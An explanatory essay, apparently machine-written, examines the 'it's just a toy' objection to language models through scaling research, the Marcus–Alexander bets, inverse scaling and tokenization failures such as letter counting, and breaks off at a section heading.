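# The "it's just a toy" objection to modern machine learning and how to assess it

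## What the objection says and what a failure could mean

The toy objection is an argument against modern machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Critics point to a system's simple failure, meaning a wrong answer on a task that most people find easy, and conclude that the system lacks real ability, that the approach behind it will not go far, and that the system is overhyped. Critics have raised this objection against one generation of AI systems after another. Today they use it mainly against language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

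By late 2026 these programs had helped prove a famous conjecture and still failed some elementary questions. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found together with the company's model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later the Lean community certified the proof as correct after running it through several independent checkers, according to a statement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published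 four days after the proof, is a set of elementary questions that leading models still get wrong some of the time. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from more than one company get it wrong.

The two tasks differ in working conditions as well as difficulty. A trained mathematician worked with Claude, their collaboration produced over 250,000 pages, and Lean would have caught any false step. Kelly and colleagues wanted to measure the model alone, so they asked for an answer in a single exchange, without outside tools. The contrast is still strange, because a child can count mugs without tools.

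Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, named this unevenness in a July 2024 post, *Jagged Intelligence*. Karpathy's examples were models that could solve complex mathematics problems but wrongly answered which of 9.11 and 9.9 is bigger, made senseless moves at tic-tac-toe, or counted only two of the three r's in "barrier". *Phrase*, a note on the American Dialect Society's mailing list (ADS-L), suggests that the adjective came from a 2023 paper about a "jagged technological frontier", where AI can do some tasks easily but can't do others that seem no harder.

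### Where a language model's abilities come from

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. It receives text as tokens, which are chunks, often several letters long, that it takes in as single units. An essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in The Yale Review, also called *Jagged Intelligence*, explains the training. The model receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary. A separate program then adjusts the parameters to make the correct word more probable. After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", a well-trained model gives "deserved" a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. The process repeats over enormous numbers of web pages, books and transcripts. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, had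 about 175 billion parameters. Developers found that performance generally improves with scale, meaning more parameters and more data and computation for training.

To turn a model that predicts text well into a useful assistant, companies train it further, for example by having people choose the best of several answers and adjusting the model towards their choices. Many recent systems are reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. According to the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini's *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek made one of these, r1, by giving an existing model a great many hard problems and, whenever it got one right, training it to do more of whatever it had done. The finished model usually runs inside a harness, software that supplies tools, memory and repeated attempts. Elicitation is the choice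 of prompt, settings and equipment that brings out what a model can do.

A wrong answer on a screen can therefore originate in several places, and the screen does not show which.

### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the toy objection looks like this:

1. The system fails simple task T.
2. Anything with the ability that people credit to the system (reasoning, say, or understanding) would pass T.
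3. So the system lacks that ability.
4. It lacks the ability because of the basic approach on which its makers built it.
5. So the approach will not get there, however far its makers push it, and the system is overhyped.

Few critics would accept every step of the objection, and careful critics tend to defend only part of it. It is still useful to set out the whole objection, because its steps lead to three separate conclusions about what the system can do now, the future of the approach, and hype. Any of these can be true while the others are false. Carlini draws a comparison with the internet bubble of 1998 to 2000, when investors expected too much too soon from a technology that later had a large effect. The charge of hype was right in that case, even though a forecast of failure would have been wrong. Carlini also describes the reverse case, in which language models stop improving within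 a year or two but are already good enough to go into a great many products. The approach would then have reached its limit, and whether anyone had overhyped it would depend on what they had promised.

The objection depends mostly on step 2, which is usually sound for people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and a century of testing has confirmed the pattern. Anyone who can prove a theorem about prime numbers can also say which of two decimals is larger. If a supposed mathematician could not, people would naturally suspect fraud. Teachers and employers rely on such inferences all the time, since nobody can test a person on everything.

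The assumption that related abilities come together has often failed for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could fairly easily reach adult level at checkers or on intelligence tests, but could not match the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Mitchell finds a similar pattern in present systems, where skill at one task does not predict skill at similar tasks as it often does in people. She takes this as a mark against the systems, a sign that whatever internal picture of the world they have is unlike a human one. She may well be right, but the pattern also weakens step 2. If related abilities do not come together, failing at T is weaker evidence about neighbouring abilities than the same failure would be in a person.

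Enthusiasts make the same assumption in the other direction if they conclude from the Riemann proof that Claude must be good at everything easier than the Riemann hypothesis. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Mitchell similarly objects to giving models bar exams and IQ tests, because these are designed for candidates who have not memorised a large part of the internet.

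A critic can rescue step 2 by choosing a T that is part of the ability in question. For example, comparing 9.11 and 9.9 is part of arithmetic, so a wrong answer is evidence about a model's arithmetic, though it is little evidence about its poetry. Even then, the failure may reflect performance (what the model does on one occasion under particular conditions) rather than competence (its underlying ability). Tired accountants make mistakes in addition, and nobody concludes that they cannot add. Similarly, it seems odd to say that a model lacks the ability to count mugs if it usually counts them correctly, even though its occasional mistakes seem to make it unwise to trust it with the task.

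### What can cause a simple failure

Step 4 treats two kinds of shortcoming as one. A limit of the approach is a failure that no system built on the same basic method could overcome, however large or well equipped. A limit of the system comes from the particular model's size, training, input format, settings or equipment, and another system of the same kind could avoid it. Only a limit of the approach supports the pessimistic forecast in step 5. The two look identical when the failure occurs, so telling them apart takes an experiment that changes one factor and keeps the others the same.

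| Possible cause | How it leads to a wrong answer | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the model | Too few parameters, or too little training, for the skill to form | A larger model of the same design passes |
| Input format | Tokens or a coarse encoding of the picture hide the detail that matters | The model passes when the same content arrives in another form |
| Room to compute | The model has to answer at once | It passes when it can write out steps first |
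| Tools | The model has no calculator, code or memory to draw on | It passes inside a better harness |
| Wording | The prompt is ambiguous, or contains something that distracts | A plainer version of the question gets the right answer |
| Training data | The data lacked the skill, or contained a similar puzzle with a different answer | New training removes the error, or an unfamiliar version of the puzzle does |
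| Limit of the approach | The basic method cannot produce the ability | No such change helps in any system of the kind, or a proof rules success out |

A single error may have two or three of the causes in these rows. The causes also differ in how much evidence they need. One system that passes is enough to refute a supposed limit of the approach, provided the answer wasn't in its training data. Establishing such a limit takes far more evidence, because a change nobody has tried yet might work.

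People can also disagree about what counts as the same approach. Suppose a model fails at long multiplication without tools but succeeds by writing a short program. Under the definition above, the approach has passed, because a tool is a piece of equipment. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known critic of language models, has long argued that neural networks need explicit symbolic machinery beside them. On that view, the program looks more like a concession that the network isn't enough by itself. Some arguments about whether language models "can" do something are about what counts as part of the approach, with little dispute over the facts.

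### Two meanings of "toy"

In research, a toy problem is a small artificial task for studying a method. Critics also use "toy" as an insult for a task they think is too small to teach anything about real ones. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, heard that complaint from the builders of expert systems, programs that held a lot of practical knowledge. McCarthy (1987), in *In defense of toy domains*, replied that the small examples contained difficulties that the expert systems had so far avoided and would eventually have to handle. He compared the complaint to a bridge builder objecting that metallurgists test samples of steel.

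In the present dispute, the critics are the ones using toy problems. Defenders of language models often point out that counting the r's in a word has no practical value. The critics can give McCarthy's reply that a weak sample is a good reason to worry about the bridge. But an engineer can learn from a sample because the same steel goes into the bridge. A counting error is informative in the same way only if its cause also affects the tasks people care about. If the model miscounts because tokens hide the letters, the defect is real but has little bearing on whether the model can follow a proof.

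The other use of "toy" comes from business. In a 2010 essay, reposted by the news site Mediaite as *When Toys Disrupt*, the technology investor Chris Dixon argued that people always dismiss the next big thing as a toy at first. He drew on the business scholar Clayton Christensen, whose theory of disruptive technology starts from the observation that technologies tend to improve faster than users' needs grow. At first, a new product falls short of those needs. The first telephone could carry a voice only a mile or two, and Western Union, the leading telegraph company, declined to acquire it because it didn't see how its main customers, businesses and railroads, would use it. The company failed to foresee how fast the telephone would improve.

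This pattern does not answer the toy objection, though people sometimes quote it as if it did. Dixon never said that every apparent toy succeeds, and the technology blog Techdirt called that inference a logic failure in its response, *The Next Big Innovation Will Start Out Looking Like A Toy* (2010). Dixon's examples, including the telephone, the personal computer and Skype, are all products that succeeded. His essay does not count the toys that stayed toys, so it gives no odds that a new one will succeed.

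Dixon's argument does offer a test, which is to treat a product as a process and ask whether a strong outside force, such as cheaper chips, will keep improving it. Language models do rather well on this test, since growing computation and data have driven much of their progress. But such a force can weaken. Carlini notes that the most expensive training run of 2019 cost a few tens of thousands of dollars and that the largest runs five years later cost tens of millions, then compares this growth with NASA's history. The agency's share of the US federal budget grew about fortyfold in its first seven years and halved in the next five, and the Moon landings stopped. *The next big tech trend will start out looking like a toy*, Dixon's later version of the argument, puts AI among the trends whose importance few people doubt and names blockchains as the toy that people underestimate.

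### Who argues what

Marcus has for years cited simple failures as evidence against language models, often with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. Mitchell cites them too, but is more interested in what kind of intelligence the errors reveal. The blogger Scott Alexander and the independent writer Gwern Branwen expect most such failures to disappear as models grow and users learn to prompt them. Alexander has argued with Marcus about this in public.

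The two camps overlap. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, wrote with the philosopher Jacob Browning in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, which is a strong form of step 4. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that predicting text well requires understanding the world and that these systems have come to understand it. But Mitchell also quotes him as saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that the problem is fundamental.

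Carlini's essay is of particular interest because he once held the toy view and gave it up. In talks between about 2018 and 2021, he treated language models as "fun toys" with no practical use. He kept this view after GPT-2, GPT-3 and even Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that could explain jokes, which he found cute. He held it because he thought that training on next-word prediction could not produce coherent text beyond a few paragraphs, and he was fairly certain that it would not lead a model to form an internal picture of the world. Later models exceeded every limit he might have set and became extremely useful in his own work.

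What he took from this was mostly uncertainty. A tall tower will never reach the Moon, and physics explains why, but he knows of no comparable law for language models, only a series of lines that people have drawn with confidence and then had to move. He still suspected in March 2025 that something fundamental would get in the way of continued exponential growth, and admitted to having no idea what. The candidate he found hardest to dismiss was that models cannot generate new knowledge. Twenty months later came the Riemann proof, and in mathematics at least that line has gone as well. (Carlini joined Anthropic the week after he published the essay, and the essay mentions it.)

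Carlini has little patience with people who post a model's silliest mistake for others to laugh at. He writes that nobody should judge a system by the cases where it performs worst, just as nobody should complain that a calculator makes a terrible hammer. This is a fair reply to step 3, but it is less convincing for someone deciding whether to leave the system unsupervised, because then the worst cases are the ones that matter. Carlini himself fears that companies will hand important decisions to models that are usually right. His challenge to critics is more useful: write down tasks that people find trivial and that they are confident no model will solve in the near future, then wait a year or two. He put the chance that the models would win at about 70 percent.

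## Failures that disappeared in later and larger models

Gary Marcus and Scott Alexander did something like Carlini's test well before he proposed it. Marcus published easy questions that GPT-2 and then GPT-3 got wrong, and in 2022 Alexander tried a number of them on a newer model, which got most of them right. Alexander also bet a reader that AI systems would soon draw scenes they were then getting badly wrong, and he won. He attributed both improvements to model size. There is a good theoretical reason why size might matter, but the newer models also differed from the old ones in other ways.

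### Why a bigger model might stop making an error

A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives it in bits per character, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no answers the model would need to identify the next character. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits. Learning how common each letter is brings this down to about 5, and learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense.

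After that the gains become tiny. Gwern's example is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because he likes sweet things". Every reader notices the wrong pronoun, but always getting such pronouns right, instead of guessing, would improve a model's score by less than 0.02 bits per character. Saying that someone is alive and then, ten sentences later, dead worsens the score by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. People predicting the same kind of text reach about 0.7 bits, and Gwern thinks that most of what we call reasoning is in the last small gains before that figure.

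So how silly an error looks has little to do with how much it adds to the loss. A small model first learns spelling and common phrases, because these reduce the loss most. It learns the rule about pronouns only if it has capacity left after learning these common patterns.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, made this idea mathematical. They suppose that knowledge comes in separate pieces, which they call quanta, and that a model learns them in order of how often the training text calls for them. Suppose the k-th piece comes up with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α), where α is some positive number. A model with the first n pieces still makes errors on all the others, and the sum of their frequencies shrinks roughly as 1/n^α. If n grows in proportion to the number of parameters N, then

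L − E ∝ N^(−α)

where L is the loss and E is the part of it that no model could remove. With α at 0.5, for example, halving the removable loss takes four times as many parameters. This is a power law, the same smooth curve that researchers find when they plot the loss of real models against their size. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, a 2026 paper that retells the derivation, adds that the number of pieces depends on the amount of distinct text as well as on parameters. The blogger Beren (2026), in *Whence the Fractals in our Stars*, argues that the curve comes mainly from natural data, which contain ever rarer features, and much less from the design of the network.

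On this account, each ability arrives fairly suddenly while average performance improves smoothly. A simple failure could mean only that the model is too small, or has been trained on too little text, to have acquired the relevant ability. But Michaud and colleagues confirmed their prediction on toy datasets and call their evidence from language models tentative. Beren (2026), in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, points out that the clear scaling laws relate parameters and data to loss on one fixed kind of text, and that people apply them much more widely. No law gives the model size at which a particular failure will disappear. Gwern listed several ways in which scaling might have failed, such as needing more text than exists.

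### Marcus's questions, asked again

In January 2020 Marcus described GPT-2's mistakes in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, an article in the online magazine The Gradient. He typed the start of a passage and let the model continue it. One passage began "I put two trophies on a table, and then add another", and the model had to supply the total. GPT-2 continued with "five trophies and I'm like, 'Well, I can live with that, right?'" Marcus concluded that after so much money and data it was time to consider different approaches, which is nearly the full toy objection.

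Alexander reran nine of these failures in June 2022 on the newest version of GPT-3 and published the answers in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. This time the model gave the total as three trophies, and it answered that someone from Hamburg would speak German, where GPT-2 had answered English. Alexander scored it at between five and seven out of nine, depending on how strictly the answers are judged. He also tried a similar prompt of his own for each one, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand, and found no sign that it had.

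By then Marcus had a second list of failures, which he and Ernest Davis had published in MIT Technology Review as *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), a few months after GPT-3 came out. In one of their stories, a thirsty person with a cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." The newer version had the person take a sip to see whether the grape juice spoiled the taste. Alexander reran six of these failures on the newer version and scored it four and a half out of six. It got the half point for a story about a lawyer with stained trousers, in which it still sent him to court in a bathing suit but added that this was not normal court attire.

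In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that models had become more likely to answer any given question correctly, but he disagreed with the conclusion Alexander drew from this. He argued that what matters is whether the general phenomenon has gone away, and that fixing particular strings of words doesn't show that it has. In his view the models still lacked any picture of how the world works and had merely seen more text. He offered to bet that he and Davis could find plenty of new failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4.

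Davis added a statistical objection that seems to me the best point in the exchange, so far as the numbers go.

Alexander had retested only the questions that the old model got wrong, so he could not have noticed any on which the new one did worse. If a model has an even chance of answering each of a hundred questions correctly each time it is asked, it will fail about fifty, and when retested on those fifty it will get about twenty-five right without having improved. When Davis went through the full set from Technology Review, he found a more modest gain, with fewer wild answers, some old errors gone and some new ones.

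In 2023 a reader of Alexander's blog gave GPT-4 all fifteen problems, and it answered every one correctly. Luck in retesting can't easily explain that result. Contamination, meaning the presence of test questions in the training data, is a more serious worry, because the prompts had been on the internet for years. The reader reworded a couple of them and GPT-4 did just as well, which slightly reduces that worry.

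Alexander turned down Marcus's bet because he agreed that GPT-4 would still make mistakes. In a further post on Astral Codex Ten, he argued that such mistakes don't justify predicting failure. GPT-3 had roughly a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, which had about a billion, and it reasoned better. Alexander guessed, irresponsibly by his own account, that a human brain has the equivalent of 100 trillion. He could not see how errors at the two smaller sizes ruled out success at the largest. He also put the questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73 percent to GPT-3's 63 percent, and asked whether the child lacked a picture of the world too. One child is a small sample, but the comparison is a problem for step 2 of the toy objection, since nobody thinks that five-year-olds are built on the wrong principles. Alexander put his confidence in his own theory at close to 50-50.

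The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, doubted that each new GPT would avoid the previous one's mistakes. He added that even if it did, this would not show that human language works the same way, or that the models were approaching general intelligence. That is fair, but it supports a different claim from the one Marcus made in 2020.

### The image bet

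DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator of 2022, usually drew most of the things a prompt mentioned but attached them to each other wrongly. The skill it lacked is compositionality, which means putting parts together in the right relations. Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of the problem. A reader called Vitor replied that it would take a real internal model of the world, and in June 2022 they bet $100 on five prompts:

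- a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

The best model available on June 1, 2025 would make ten images for each prompt. A prompt counted as passed if at least one of the ten had every detail right, and Alexander needed three passes out of five.

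Alexander announced victory after three months in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, using pictures from Google's Imagen. Readers protested, and Surge AI, which employs people to rate AI output, offered to judge. Sixteen months later, its head tested newer models in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (Chen, 2024). Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* recounts the whole history.

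| Date | Best model tried | Prompts passed | Who scored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 (Alexander had claimed 3) | Surge AI's raters |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI's raters |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, with Gwern as the agreed judge |

The September 2022 dispute shows how easily a hopeful judge sees what he is looking for. Imagen would not generate images of people, so Alexander had asked for robots, and he accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer. Surge AI asked its raters to guess the prompts from the pictures alone. Nobody guessed that the robot was a farmer or that it stood in a cathedral, and nobody mentioned lipstick on the fox. When raters were shown the prompts, the cat was the only picture they clearly accepted. They split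 evenly on the llama, because the bell on its tail looked more like a globe. Raters who compared Imagen with the older DALL-E 2 preferred DALL-E 2 on two of the five prompts.

Progress was slower than many people expected. Users of a prediction market had given 62 percent odds that some model would win by the end of 2023, and none did. The winning rule was generous, since one correct picture out of ten was enough to pass a prompt. In January 2024 DALL-E 3 drew the cat correctly nine times in ten and the farmer only twice, and both counted as passes. GPT-4o's five pictures were a clearer success because each was correct on the first try.

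In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet but denied that image models had mastered compositionality. His first reason was contamination, since the five prompts had been public for three years and a company can easily prepare training pictures for any known problem. His second was that a model can pass some tests of a skill without having the skill. Within a few minutes he found new scenes that GPT-4o could not draw. One was a stage with five characters, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. GPT-4o gave the person two arms, the bear two heads and the bicycle one wheel, and three more attempts were no better. He predicted that such examples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

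The contamination argument is hard to rule out, since OpenAI does not publish its training data. But publishing the prompts was evidently not enough for a model to succeed, since Imagen 3 still left the lipstick off the fox two and a half years later. Marcus also reports a success that counts against his explanation. GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, a scene of the same type as those in the bet but not one of them. His second argument is stronger, because Alexander himself found that GPT-4o could not draw a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a set headline and a raven with a key, all in one picture. By 2025 the models could handle a few objects in unusual relations but still failed when there were many objects, or when a familiar thing had the wrong number of parts.

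Some errors with object parts have since disappeared. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025) reports that ChatGPT, when asked for a violin with strings but no bridge, drew the bridge in all three attempts in November 2024 but correctly left it out in July 2025. When asked for a coffee cup with many holes, it still drew a physically impossible one. In *What scaling does and doesn’t buy you*, Marcus praised the graphics of Google's Nano Banana but maintained that parts and wholes remained a problem.

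The evidence from 2026 consists mostly of single pictures. In *Image generation*, a June 2025 update to the essay *Horse rides astronaut*, Marcus uses a horse riding an astronaut as an example of an unusual phrase that statistical matching should get wrong. In April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) posted a picture by ChatGPT Images 2.0 of a horse riding an astronaut who rides a pelican on a bicycle. The riders are in the right order, although the astronaut has gripping toes. The same model did worse in Will Keleher's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can’t Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*. Keleher asks every new image generator for a spider without its left front leg. Nano Banana's spider still had eight legs. Images 2.0 removed the wrong leg, and when Keleher asked for a correction, it produced a spider with five legs.

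### What else changed besides size

Alexander's reruns do not isolate the effect of size, although the full title of his first post is *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*. Marcus identified the newer GPT-3 as InstructGPT, a version OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Alexander called it bigger, but the InstructGPT models OpenAI described publicly were no larger than the original GPT-3. His six-question rerun may therefore have measured the effect of extra training on a model of the same size.

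The image models differ from each other even more. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*, ChatGPT Images 2.0 works through a request before drawing, which DALL-E 2 did not do. *A New Top Banana* (Toback, 2026) describes the change from older generators as architectural. If such a model draws the horse on top of the astronaut, the improvement could come from its size, its training pictures or the reasoning step.

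This matters little for the toy objection's forecast, because a success by any system of the same general kind shows that the failure was not a limit of the approach. But anyone who expects the next failure to disappear just because the next model will be larger needs evidence from models that share a design and training data and differ only in size.

### Comparing sizes within one family

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) compares five models from the OLMo family, with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters, trained on the same body of text. The researchers added two invented tasks to this text: comparing two tokens according to a hidden order, and addition that wraps around, as on a clock. Neither task was likely to occur in ordinary text, so the researchers could control how often examples appeared, from about a thousand per batch of training data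 to one every ten batches. They kept half of the 10,000 possible examples for testing, so memorising the other half would not improve a model's test results.

The larger models learned from much rarer examples than the smaller ones did, and they got unseen cases right. They could do this because they retained more of what they learned from one rare example until the next. Each batch of training text changes a model's parameters a little. In a small model, the changes from common text soon overwrite those from a rare example, so the model starts almost from scratch at the next one. A larger model has enough room for the common patterns, and once it has learned them, common text changes its parameters less. The changes from the rare example survive, and the next one adds to them. In a test of this explanation, the total number of examples stayed the same but they came in clumps with longer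 gaps between, and the models learned the task less well.

Huang and colleagues also worked out the order of learning exactly in a simplified setting, a mixture of 32 regression tasks (tasks of predicting numbers from other numbers). Each feature has a utility

u = π × λ

where π is how often its task comes up and λ is how much of that task the feature explains. A model with room for N features ends up with the N that have the highest utility. A small model can therefore fail at a task that it could have learned perfectly well alone, and unlimited data of the same mixture would not help. More parameters would, and so would making the task more common. Their largest OLMo model is tiny next to commercial ones, but this is direct evidence that size alone can remove a simple failure.

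Increasing a model's size can also create failures. In 2022 a group of researchers offered prizes for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, a pattern they call inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that 11 of the 99 entries won. The tasks were easy for people, and human raters agreed with the intended answers at least 98 percent of the time. One task was to complete "A beagle is not a type of" with either "dog" or "pigeon". Small models answered more or less at random, while larger ones preferred "dog", as if the "not" were missing.

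The researchers propose that several of the tasks each contain an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. In the beagle example, the easy part is connecting beagles with dogs, and the hard part is applying the negation. A small model can do neither, so it guesses. A medium-sized model can do only the easy part, so it is wrong almost every time. If this explanation is right, a still larger model should learn to do both and answer correctly.

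In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested that prediction with PaLM, whose largest version had about five times the training computation of any model in the contest. With this model included, accuracy fell with size and then rose again on six of the eleven tasks, rose throughout on one, and kept falling on four.

The recovery was often partial. McKenzie and colleagues note that on three of the six U-shaped tasks, including the negated questions, the largest PaLM still did worse than small ones. They also report results for GPT-4 on five tasks, including one about logical inference where it was nearly perfect. Most families of models had gone from almost 100 percent to almost zero on that task as they grew. Every correct answer in it was "yes", so a change in the models' general preference between "yes" and "no" may explain part of the swing. On a task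 that asked for a famous saying with a different ending, GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model. The curve was reversed on another task, where models were told to copy or capitalise a sentence and ignore any command inside it. They improved with size up to a point, then got worse as they became better at following commands.

Larger models still do worse than smaller ones on some problems. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems, out of 1,485 from standard tests, on which models with up to 10 billion parameters beat models with 70 billion or more. As the title suggests, though, limiting the length of answers can change which model looks better.

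Neither larger models nor more training text makes much difference to some errors. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (Renduchintala and Bhatia, 2026) tested grammar with BLiMP, which covers 67 patterns of English. Each question pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, and the model passes if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability. Guessing would score 50 percent. One pattern concerns words like "himself": "It's himself that the cashier blamed" is acceptable, but "It's himself that blamed the cashier" isn't. A small GPT-2 model scored 37.2 percent on this pattern after training on 100 million tokens and 36.2 percent after 10 billion. Llama 3, a much larger family, scored 55 percent with 8 billion parameters and 49.6 percent with 70 billion.

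Renduchintala and Bhatia found that changing the training data could raise these figures, which on their own might well suggest a limit of the approach. When they trained the small GPT-2 again on 100 million tokens, with 1 percent replaced by text that contained the pattern, its score rose to 78.9 percent. Replacing only 0.01 percent, which included about 30 examples, raised it to 72.3 percent. They did the same for the model's nine worst patterns, all of which had scored below chance. Eight improved substantially, although two of those stayed under 50 percent. Random synthetic text had no such effect, so the gains came from the examples themselves.

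These results fit Huang and colleagues' account, in which a pattern's frequency and a model's size can substitute for each other. A pattern may be so rare in web text that even 70 billion parameters don't make up for it, while a few dozen examples do. The exception is the ninth pattern, which requires the model to match a word like "herself" with the right noun when another noun is closer. The score on that pattern fell from 49 percent to 46. Renduchintala and Bhatia suggest that it may need many more examples or a network with a stronger built-in bias towards grammatical structure. They tried only one small model and never went above 1 percent of the data, so either explanation could be right.

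## How text and pictures reach the model

A model can also fail because of the form in which it receives a question. Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer converts it into numbers, so the model never works on the letters themselves. Pictures go through a similar conversion. Some of the best-known simple failures, such as miscounting the r's in "strawberry", begin at this stage.

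### From letters to numbers

Developers build the tokenizer before they train the model. The usual method is byte-pair encoding, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains for beginners. The method starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large body of text. Common words end up as one token, and rare words as several. Each token has a number in a fixed list. When someone types a question, the tokenizer cuts the text into these tokens and passes only their numbers to the model. The model looks up a set of learned values for each number and computes with those values.

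A token's number doesn't indicate how the token is spelled. *Say Anything but This* (Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee, 2026) gives the example of "unbelievable", which can be the single number 66917 or the three numbers 602, 8145 and 179086, for "un", "bel" and "ievable". A person who received only 66917 could not say how many e's are in the word without having learned this elsewhere, and a model is in the same position.

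"Strawberry" may reach the model as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", according to Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*. To count the r's, the model must have learned from its training text that the first token contains one r, the second none and the third two, and then add these numbers. It can learn such facts from dictionaries and from people spelling out their names. A model that had learned only which tokens contain an r, and not how many, would answer two, which may explain why models have famously given that wrong answer. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4o often miscounted the r's in 7,790 randomly chosen words, so the problem is not limited to "strawberry".

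The strawberry question is no longer a very useful test. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the leading models answered it correctly by late 2025 but still failed on slight variations. Gemini, for example, failed when "strawberry" was misspelled with an extra r and the question included a distracting parenthesis. The paper also presents signs that developers had trained recent models on the question.

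Spelling the word out first helps because each letter the model writes becomes a separate token it can work from, but this is not always enough. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) includes an answer in which a model wrote out all ten letters correctly, said it could find one r, and concluded that there were two. Grzankowski and his co-authors, who are philosophers, compare the strawberry error to a limit of perception and think it tells us little about a model's ability to reason. That seems right when tokens hide the letters, but this model had written the letters out and still miscounted.

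Arithmetic has a similar problem. A tokenizer that groups digits in threes from the left cuts 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7, and 89123 into 891 and 23. The pieces do not line up, because the 7 holds only units while the 23 holds tens and units. Grouping from the right, as commas do, gives 1, 234 and 567 for the first number and 89 and 123 for the second. The model can then add piece by piece, getting 690, 323 and 1, for a total of 1,323,690. Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse studied the effect of tokenization on arithmetic in 2024, and Ayoobi and colleagues, reviewing such work, report that changing how digits are grouped substantially shifts accuracy and changes the kind of errors models make. A wrong sum is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot add if the model gets it right once someone adds commas.

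### Phantom edits

Ayoobi and colleagues tested whether models treat different token versions of a word as the same word. They bracketed 5 percent of the words in news articles of 100 to 600 words, skipping very common ones such as "the". They then told eleven open models, with between 270 million and 30 billion parameters, to replace only the bracketed words.

In more than 11,000 attempts, the models sometimes replaced the word and sometimes copied it. They also sometimes made what Ayoobi and colleagues call a phantom edit, producing different token numbers that spell the same word, so a reader sees no change. Larger models did this too. In Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, which the researchers examined more closely, about 72 percent of phantom edits exchanged one single token for another. Most tokenizers have two entries for a common word, one with a space in front and one without, and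 the researchers identify this duplication as a main source of the problem.

The researchers conclude that the models treat a new token number as a new word. The brackets may explain some of the cases more simply. A word directly after a bracket has no space in front of it, while the same word in running text does, so a model that copied the word and dropped the bracket would change the token without "editing" anything. When the researchers blocked the tokens involved, phantom edits fell to between 0 and 5 percent of outcomes. Blocking a token is bound to reduce its use. More interestingly, most of the models also copied less often and produced more real replacements, which shows that they could already find another word.

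Ayoobi and colleagues call the fault architectural and argue that adding parameters does not systematically fix it. This can be true without the fault being a limit of the whole approach. Developers choose the tokenizer before training, so a larger network still receives its text through the same tokenizer. If the tokenizer is replaceable, the fault may be fixable without abandoning the approach, and researchers can test this by removing the tokenizer.

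### Models that read bytes

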